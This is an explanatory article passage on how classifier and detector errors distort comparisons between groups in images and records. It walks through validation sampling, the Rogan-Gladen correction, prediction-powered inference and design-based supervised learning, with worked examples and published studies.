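In one example, a rich neighbourhood has 70 loan applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and the lender approves all of them. A poor neighbourhood has 30 from A and 70 from B, and the lender rejects all of them. The true approval rates are 70% for A and 30% for B. If an analyst labels everyone in the rich neighbourhood A and everyone in the poor one B, the rates appear to be 100% and 0%. The gap grows from 40 points to 100 because the analyst has mislabelled exactly the members of B who got loans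 and the members of A who didn't.

In the second example, the neighbourhoods are the same, but the lender favours B within each of them. It approves 70% of A and 80% of B in the rich neighbourhood, and 20% of A and 30% of B in the poor one. Group A still has the higher approval rate overall because more of its members live in the rich neighbourhood. An analyst can also count each applicant partly in both groups, weighting them by the probability of belonging to each, which gives different results:

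| | True gap | Gap with one label per person | Gap with probability weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Second example | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |

The weights give the right answer in the first example because A and B have the same approval rate within each neighbourhood. In the second example, their approval rates differ within neighbourhoods, and the weights exaggerate the gap.

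Chen and colleagues then tested both methods, single labels and probability weights, on about 17 million US mortgage applications, using only location to predict race. Single labels overstated the approval gaps between white applicants and black or Hispanic ones. Raising the probability required for a label from 50% to 90% increased the overstatement and left 63% of applicants unlabelled. Probability weights understated the gaps because, in most places, lenders approved white applicants more often than their black or Hispanic neighbours.

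In images, the background can have the same effect as the neighbourhood. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (Dong and Wang, 2026) cites research in which features such as background colour predicted gender even after the researchers removed the person from the picture.

Suppose a researcher has 100 photos of women and 100 of men, and uses a classifier that labels each person's sex to find out which sex appears more often in kitchens. The classifier correctly labels 95% of women and 80% of men in kitchens, and 80% of women and 95% of men elsewhere. If 60 of the women and 40 of the men are in kitchens, the classifier is right about 89% of each sex, but the measured gap between the shares of women and men in kitchens is 30 percentage points instead of 20. If the classifier were 89% accurate for both sexes in every setting, the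 measured gap would be about 16 points. With the original error rates and half of each sex in kitchens, the measured gap would be 15 points even though the true gap was zero.

What counts as a labelling error also depends on the research question. Dong and Wang distinguish a person's own gender identity from the gender others perceive. Generated people have only a perceived gender. Perceived gender may also be what matters in a study of film, but audiences judge it from voices and dialogue as well as faces, so a classifier that uses only faces may label gender differently than audiences do.

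### Wrong labels and missing labels

In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) measured these effects on 19,998 North Carolina voters who had reported their race. They tested software that guesses race from names, sometimes with addresses, so the sizes of the errors don't carry over to images. Of these voters, 73.3% of those who were black and 20.4% of those who were white were registered Democrats. When the software's guesses replaced reported race, this gap was 36% to 65% smaller, depending on the program.

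The white voters were also 4.3 years older on average than the black voters. This gap looked smaller with labels from the traditional programs and larger with labels from all three language models. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, overstated it by 6.0 years, putting it at more than 10 years.

Pipal and colleagues attribute 4.4 of the 6.0 years of error to missing labels and the rest to wrong ones. Haiku labelled only about half the voters. The black voters for whom it answered "Unknown" had an average age of 55.0, compared with 50.1 for all black voters, so leaving them out made black voters seem younger. Haiku was right about 89% of the voters it did label, but readers could not detect the age error from that figure.

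A larger sample doesn't correct these errors and only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong answer. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), a classifier's estimates of racial gaps in geographic outcomes had standard errors of about 1.7 points but missed the true gaps by an average of 6.6 points. For party registration, they missed by 24.5 points.

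Skin-tone labels are often missing from photos, especially for people in low light. If a researcher used these labels to compare how often darker- and lighter-skinned people appear in night-time street scenes, the comparison would mostly cover people in good light.

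## Validating and correcting a detector before comparing groups

Researchers can undo much of this distortion if they know the detector's error rates in each group. To estimate those rates, they need a validation sample, a set of images from their own study labelled by hand.

### Why simpler checks fall short

A vendor's accuracy figure can't replace validation on the images being studied, because it combines false positives and false negatives and describes the vendor's own test photos, perhaps at a different threshold. Even separate error rates for each group may not carry over to new images, because false positives depend on what else is in the picture. For *Detecting disparities in police deployments using dashcam data* (2023), Franchi, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues trained a detector to find New York police cars. Early versions mistook taxis, buses and white cars for police cars,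 so the false positive rate would probably have been higher in neighbourhoods with many taxis.

Checking only the images that the detector flagged saves time, but it measures precision and reveals nothing about misses. Take the earlier example of a hidden gap, in which the FPR is 2% in both groups and the TPR is 90% in A but only 75% in B:

| | True prevalence | Share flagged | Flagged images that have the feature | Unflagged images that have the feature |
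|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 10.8% | 83% | 1.1% |
| Group B | 12% | 10.8% | 84% | 3.4% |

The detector misses about 11 cases per 1,000 unflagged images in group A and 34 in group B. A researcher who checked only flagged images would not see this difference. They would find the detector equally precise in both groups and conclude that the feature was equally common.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

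A validation that avoids these problems goes in this order:

1. Fix the software version and threshold, and decide which groups to compare.
2. Within each group, draw a random sample from the images in the study.
3. Make sure that the sample includes images the detector did not flag.
4. Have at least two people label every image without seeing the detector's answer.
5. Check how often the labellers agree in each group.
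6. Estimate the TPR and FPR for each group, with confidence intervals.
7. Repeat the estimates at other thresholds.

If software also assigned people to groups, the labellers have to record each person's correct group as well as the feature. The intervals have to account for any people who appear in many photos.

A simple random sample contains few cases of a rare feature, so the researcher can label a larger share of the flagged images, but then has to weight the results. Suppose a detector flags 5,000 of 100,000 images, and people label 500 flagged images and 500 unflagged ones. They find the feature in 400 of the flagged images and 5 of the unflagged ones. Each labelled flagged image represents 10 images, and each labelled unflagged image represents 190. There are therefore about 4,000 correct flags and 950 misses, which gives a TPR of 81%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 400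 out of 405, or 99%. Because the labelled sample contains only five misses, the true TPR could be anywhere from about 65% to 93%.

Labellers shouldn't see the detector's answer because it can sway them. Someone looking at a blurred car with a box already drawn around it may well accept that it's a police car. Agreement between labellers matters because errors in their labels carry over into the correction. Suppose a detector is perfect, the true prevalence in a group is 12%, and the labellers miss a tenth of the cases. The detector's flags on those images will count as false positives, and correcting for them will lower the estimate to 10.8%, the share the labellers found. Low agreement in one group is a warning of such errors, but high agreement doesn't rule them out, since two people can make the same mistake.

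A researcher who has saved the detector's scores can repeat the analysis at other thresholds without labelling more images. The true prevalence doesn't depend on the threshold, so the corrected estimates should be similar at every threshold. If they aren't, the labelled sample may not represent the full set of images. The researcher can also check this quickly by comparing the share of images flagged in the sample with the share flagged in the full set.

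### The Rogan-Gladen correction

The formula for the share flagged, q, can be rearranged to give the prevalence:

p = (q − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. For group B, where the exact share flagged is 10.76%, it gives (10.76 − 2) ÷ (75 − 2) = 12%, the true prevalence.

In practice the error rates are only estimates. Suppose there are 100,000 photos of group B and people label a random 1,000. About 120 have the feature, and the detector flags 90 of those and about 18 of the rest. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 67% to 83% for the TPR and from about 1% to 3% for the FPR. Changing one rate at a time shows how much this matters:

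| TPR | FPR | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 2% | 13.5% |
| 83% | 2% | 10.8% |
| 75% | 1% | 13.2% |
| 75% | 3% | 10.8% |

With all sources of uncertainty combined, the interval for the corrected prevalence is about 10.3% to 13.7%. The interval for the uncorrected share flagged is much narrower, 10.6% to 11.0%, but it doesn't contain the true prevalence.

The formula works badly for rare features. If prevalence is 1%, the TPR 90% and the FPR 2%, the detector flags 2.9% of images. A researcher who overestimated the FPR as 3% would get a prevalence slightly below zero. The formula is also unstable when the TPR is close to the FPR, because it divides by the difference between them.

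### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method corrects the detector's count directly, without estimating the TPR and FPR. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set it out for averages, regressions and several other kinds of analysis. To estimate the share of images with a feature, the researcher does the following in each group:

1. Run the detector on the N unlabelled images and calculate the share it flags.
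2. Label a random sample of n other images from the same group by hand, and run the detector on those too.
3. In the labelled sample, subtract the share that people labelled yes from the share that the detector flagged. The result is the detector's average error.
4. Subtract this error from the share flagged in step 1.

The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(σ²_error ÷ n + σ²_flag ÷ N)

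where σ²_error is the variance of the detector's answer minus the human label, and σ²_flag is the variance of the detector's answers. If the detector is good, its answer usually equals the label and the first variance is small. N is large, so the second term hardly matters.

In group B, the detector flags about 10.8% of the labelled photos and people find the feature in 12.0%. Its average error is therefore −1.2 points, and subtracting that from 10.8% gives 12%. The table compares the methods for both groups, assuming 100,000 photos and 1,000 hand labels in each and a labelled sample that exactly reflects the true rates:

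| Method | Group A | Group B | Gap, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw share flagged | 10.8% ± 0.2 | 10.8% ± 0.2 | 0.0 points (−0.3 to 0.2) |
| Hand labels alone | 10.0% ± 1.9 | 12.0% ± 2.0 | 2.0 points (−0.7 to 4.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen | 10.0% ± 1.2 | 12.0% ± 1.7 | 2.0 points (−0.1 to 4.1) |
| Prediction-powered inference | 10.0% ± 1.1 | 12.0% ± 1.4 | 2.0 points (0.3 to 3.7) |

Only prediction-powered inference establishes that the feature is more common in group B. The Rogan-Gladen correction is less precise because it uses the hand labels only to estimate the detector's error rates, not to estimate directly how common the feature is.

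Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on data sets with known answers. It needed 189 hand-labelled images instead of 449 to show that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms, and 21 labels instead of 35 to show that part of the Amazon rainforest had disappeared. The reduction was smaller in other tests, such as from 900 labels to 764 for a question about gene expression. Treating the predictions as if they were correct gave an interval that missed the true value in every application.

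The method makes no assumption about how accurate the detector is, but it assumes that the labelled and unlabelled images are random samples from the same population and that the detector was not trained on the labelled images. A researcher therefore can't label only the clearest photos or borrow labels from another city. Angelopoulos and colleagues give versions for two situations in which the samples differ. If the mix of images differs in a known way, weights can correct for it. If only the prevalence differs, the error rates measured on the labelled images still apply to the unlabelled ones, and with two categories the correction is the Rogan-Gladen formula. They used the second version to count plankton in underwater images from 2014 with labels from 2013, when plankton made up a different share of the images.

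For rare features, standard prediction-powered inference (PPI) can be less precise than using hand labels alone. At a prevalence of 1%, with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%, a thousand hand labels alone give a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points, while PPI gives 0.9, because the false positives add more noise than the detector removes. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by giving the detector's answers less weight when they are less informative. In a test with few unlabelled images, it did better than both standard PPI and hand labels alone. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with software for planning studies that use PPI.

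### Design-based supervised learning

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a related method for social scientists who use language models to label documents. It works for images too. The researcher can choose some images for labelling more often than others, as long as the probabilities are known:

1. Give every image a known probability, π, of being chosen for hand-labelling. It can vary between images but can't be zero for any of them.
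2. Divide all the images at random into several parts, such as five.
3. For each part, use the hand-labelled images in the other parts to train a model that predicts the human label. The model can use the detector's answer and other information, such as the time of day.
4. Replace each image's label with ĝ + (R ÷ π) × (y − ĝ), where ĝ is the model's prediction, y is the human label, and R is 1 if the image has a human label and 0 if not.
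5. Use these corrected labels in the analysis, for example by averaging them within each group.

Suppose the model predicts 0.8 for every image in a set where only 60% have the feature, and people label one in ten. An unlabelled image keeps the value 0.8. A labelled image with the feature gets 0.8 + 0.2 ÷ 0.1 = 2.8, and a labelled image without it gets 0.8 − 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = −7.2. These values make sense only as part of an average, because each labelled image stands for ten. The average over the whole set is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (0.6 × 2.8 − 0.4 × 7.2) = 0.6, the true share.

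In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, automated labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence intervals of a regression that used them without correction contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also estimated how common various categories were in 17 collections of text, using one language model and 100 hand labels per collection. These are three of the results:

| Category | Model's accuracy | Average bias without correction | Intervals containing the truth, uncorrected | Intervals containing the truth, corrected | Typical error, hand labels alone | Typical error, corrected |
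|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 77.6% | 9.0 points | 0.6% | 96.2% | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |
| Emotion | 70.3% | 2.0 points | 67.2% | 94.0% | 3.7 points | 3.2 points |
| Toxicity | 56.6% | 34.8 points | 0.0% | 94.8% | 5.0 points | 4.9 points |

The correction worked even with the toxicity labels, but those labels were so inaccurate that the result was hardly better than using the hand labels alone.

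The guarantee depends on how the researcher chose which images to label. If labellers skip photos that are too dark to judge, those photos have no chance of getting a label, and weighting the others can't make up for that. The full set of images also has to be available at the start, so this year's labels can't correct next year's photos. The method corrects errors in the feature being measured, such as whether somebody is smiling, but not errors in the software used to assign people to groups.

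### Police cars in New York

Franchi and colleagues ran their detector on 24.8 million dashcam images from New York ride-share drivers in 2020. In residential areas, the chance of seeing a police car was 1.08 times the city average for black and Hispanic residents, 0.95 times for white residents and 0.81 times for Asian residents.

Their validation followed most of the steps above. They drew two random sets of 20,000 images, which contained 247 and 239 images with police cars, and compared the detector's performance in neighbourhoods above and below the median for income and for the share of residents of each race. They found no significant differences. But the detector flagged about 0.9% of images, so each half of the test set would have had only about 95 flagged images, and the test could easily have missed a ten-point difference in precision between the halves. A difference of that size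 is far too small to explain the nearly 20-fold range between neighbourhoods, though it could account for part of the 14% gap between black and white residents.

To correct their counts, Franchi and colleagues multiplied the share of images flagged in each area by the detector's precision, then added the unflagged share multiplied by the proportion of unflagged images that showed a police car. They used the same two city-wide rates for every area, which tends to shrink real differences because precision is higher where police cars are common. Suppose a detector has a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 0.1% in two equally photographed areas, where 0.5% and 2% of images show police cars. With city-wide rates, the method gives 0.8% and 1.7%, so a fourfold difference appears to be about twofold. The Rogan-Gladen formula would recover the right figures. Franchi and colleagues did find that a larger share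 of unflagged images showed police cars near police stations, but adjusting for distance from a station didn't significantly change their main results.

The ground truth may also omit police cars that the paid labellers overlooked, because the researchers rechecked every test image marked as showing a police car but none of the others.

*Surveilling Surveillance* (2021) ran a detector on street-view photos to estimate the number of surveillance cameras in 16 cities, and compared American neighbourhoods by racial composition. People checked the detector's hits to remove false positives. But comparing neighbourhoods also depends on the detector missing the same share of cameras in each, which can't be tested by checking hits. The paper estimated that New York had 10,100 cameras, while the city's police can reportedly access 18,000, although indoor cameras and others not visible from the street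 may explain the difference.

### Women on television news

In *Analyzing Who and What Appears in a Decade of US Cable TV*, Hong, Crichton and colleagues (2020) ran a face detector and a sex classifier on 244,038 hours of video from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. They found 263 million faces in news programmes and reported that women's screen time rose from 0.41 to 0.54 times men's between 2010 and 2019.

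People also labelled 6,000 randomly chosen faces. The classifier was right about 98.8% of the men but only 93.8% of the women, so it undercounted women. Hong and colleagues published these rates but didn't correct their main results. Their figures make it possible to compare the methods:

| Method | Women's share of faces |
|---|---|
| Classifier's raw count | 28.9% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 29.9% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 30.0% |
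| Hand labels alone | 31.5% ± 1.2 |

(Their own illustration of a correction gives 30.4%, but it contains an arithmetic slip. Adding 5.0 million women to 72.5 million and removing 2.0 million men leaves 75.5 million, not 76.5 million, so the share should be 30.1%.)

The hand-labelled figure is higher partly because the 6,000 validation faces differed from those in the news footage as a whole. The classifier labelled 30.4% of the validation faces as women, compared with 28.9% of faces in all news footage. Chance would produce a difference this large in only about one in a hundred samples. The validation faces may have included some from commercials, which the news count left out.

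The face detector is a bigger source of uncertainty, because it missed about a quarter of all faces and nobody checked whether it missed more women or men. If women make up 30% of the detected faces, their true share could be about 27% or 33%, depending on whether they make up 20% or 40% of the missed ones. Many of the missed faces were in the background of crowds, and a researcher interested in presenters and guests could reasonably ignore those.

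The rise in the ratio of women to men is better supported. The detector found 81% of faces in 2010 and 72% in 2019, but this decline affects the ratio only if it differed between women and men. To produce the whole rise, the detection rate for women would have had to grow by about a third relative to the rate for men.

### Children's books and politicians' photos

*What We Teach About Race and Gender* used software to measure skin colour, race, sex and age in a century of award-winning children's books. Characters with darker skin became more common over time, but the most influential books showed lighter skin on average than the others, even among characters of the same race. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago says the software finds faces in photos and illustrations, classifies their skin colour and then predicts the other attributes. It acknowledges that such tools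 reflect biases in their training data, but says they can be more replicable than hand-coding and can process far more images.

A program can repeat the same error on every page, so a replicable comparison can still be biased. If the influential books have a different style of illustration, and the program misses more dark faces in that style, the characters in those books will appear lighter on average than they are. Validating the program for this study would require a separate random sample of pages from each set of books. People can at least measure skin colour in the printed picture, whereas the race of a drawn character may depend on the story.

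Carsten Schwemmer and colleagues tested Google's image-labelling service on photos of members of the US Congress and images that the members had posted on Twitter. Biometric Update's *For image recognition systems the world still looks like daddy knows best* reports that the service failed to recognise women in 74% of the images that showed them, and men in 55%. Its false positive rates were about 1% for women and 2% for men. Suppose women and men each appear in 40% of a politician's photos. The service would find women in 11% and men in 19%, so a researcher would think men appeared almost twice as often. Correcting for the service's error rates with the Rogan-Gladen formula would give 40% for both.

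The service labelled Congresswoman Lucille Roybal-Allard "smiling" and "television presenter", and Senator Steve Daines "official" and "businessperson". According to GESIS's *New publication shows gender bias in image recognition systems*, women's photos received three times as many labels about physical appearance as men's. The study found that labels can be both correct and biased, since the service reports only some of the many labels that would be true. If reviewers judge only whether each label is right, they will miss cases where the service left out a man's smile. They need to check every photo for smiles, then compare how often the service mentioned them for smiling women and smiling men. Lockhart (2020), in *Gender bias in image labeling systems*, says that he and his co-authors meant the paper as a framework for researchers who use such systems and those who audit them.

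### Emotion and attractiveness

Some traits, such as emotion, have no agreed ground truth. In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), Lauren Rhue ran photos of professional basketball players through programs from Face++ and Microsoft. Both assigned more negative emotions to black players than to white players. Face++ rated black players as angrier even after Rhue adjusted for how much the players were smiling.

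The programs' scores for the players differed by race, but it's unclear how much of the difference was error because nobody knows what the players were feeling. Human ratings don't settle the question, because people may also tend to see anger in black men's neutral faces. Their labels would then agree with the program's, and a biased program would pass the validation. It would be safer to measure something visible, such as whether the corners of the mouth are raised. Researchers could also test the program without knowing what anyone felt by putting the same expression on edited faces of different races. If what matters is how viewers see a face, the ground truth can be the ratings of a specified group, but the result then applies only to perceived anger.

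In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) asked eight image generators for portraits of people, either with no emotion specified or with one of six emotions, such as fear. They then used software to label 56,000 faces by sex, race, age and attractiveness.

The researchers first tested the demographic classifier on real photos, where it identified sex correctly 97% of the time and race 90% of the time. They then tested it on faces from the same generators, using prompts that specified sex, race and age. It identified at least 97% of each sex correctly for every emotion. It did poorly on Indian and Latino faces in real photos, so they combined those groups with Middle Eastern people into a single category. Human raters also confused the three groups with one another.

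Testing on the generators' own output is better than relying on real photos. But the prompt served as the ground truth, and faces generated from a prompt like "young Asian female" may be more typical, and so easier to classify, than faces generated without a specified race. The largest findings would hold even if the software made many errors. Young black women made up 1.3% of faces on average, compared with 5.3% expected from the world's population. For classification errors to explain that gap, the software would have to miss about three-quarters of the young black women in the images.

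The attractiveness results are less secure. On real photos, the software misclassified 22.7% of women and 9.3% of men. Wei and colleagues didn't correct for this, arguing that it should have little effect because they compared faces showing each emotion with neutral faces from the same group. That argument holds only if the errors are the same for emotional and neutral faces. They checked the software on faces generated with the prompts "attractive" and "plain", which doesn't show how accurately it classifies grimacing faces. The share of faces it rated as unattractive rose from 3.4% with neutral prompts to 46% with prompts for disgust.

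### When validation is impossible

Sometimes a researcher has only the detector's totals, or can't get permission to look at the images. It may still be possible to calculate bounds. If the TPR is at least t and the FPR is at most f, the prevalence lies between (q − f) ÷ (1 − f) and q ÷ t. With a TPR of at least 60% and an FPR of at most 5%, two invented comparisons come out like this:

| Share flagged (A, B) | Possible prevalence in A | Possible prevalence in B | Conclusion |
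|---|---|---|---|
| 8%, 20% | 3.2% to 13.3% | 15.8% to 33.3% | More common in B |
| 10%, 15% | 5.3% to 16.7% | 10.5% to 25.0% | Direction unknown |

Researchers need to justify the limits t and f, for example with the worst results from tests on similar images. Without limits, the share flagged is compatible with every prevalence from 0% to 100%. Researchers can also report how different the error rates would have to be to explain the gap. In the earlier example of a false gap, FPRs of 2% and 5% were enough to produce a gap of 2.7 points, and readers can judge whether the FPRs are likely to differ that much.

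If the bounds overlap, the researcher shouldn't claim that one group has more of the feature. If there is no agreed ground truth, as with anger in a photo, error rates are undefined, and it's better not to publish a group comparison as a finding about people. Franchi and colleagues had a milder version of this problem detecting police officers on foot. Their labellers kept confusing officers with construction workers and cyclists in reflective vests, so the researchers left out foot patrols and compared neighbourhoods only by police cars.
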